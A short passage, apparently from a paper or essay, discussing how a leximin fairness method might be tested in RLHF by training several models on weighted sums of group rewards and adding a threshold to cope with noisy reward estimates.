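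The method of Hartman and colleagues suggests how such a test might work, because it needs only a way to maximize weighted sums, and training on a weighted sum of group rewards is a standard form of RLHF. Developers could train several models with different weights and pick one at random for each conversation. Each training run would be expensive and would only approximately maximize its weighted sum. If the normalized rewards were accurate only to within 0.05, the later rounds of leximin would often respond to noise, so a first experiment would benefit from a threshold of the kind Henzinger and colleagues propose.
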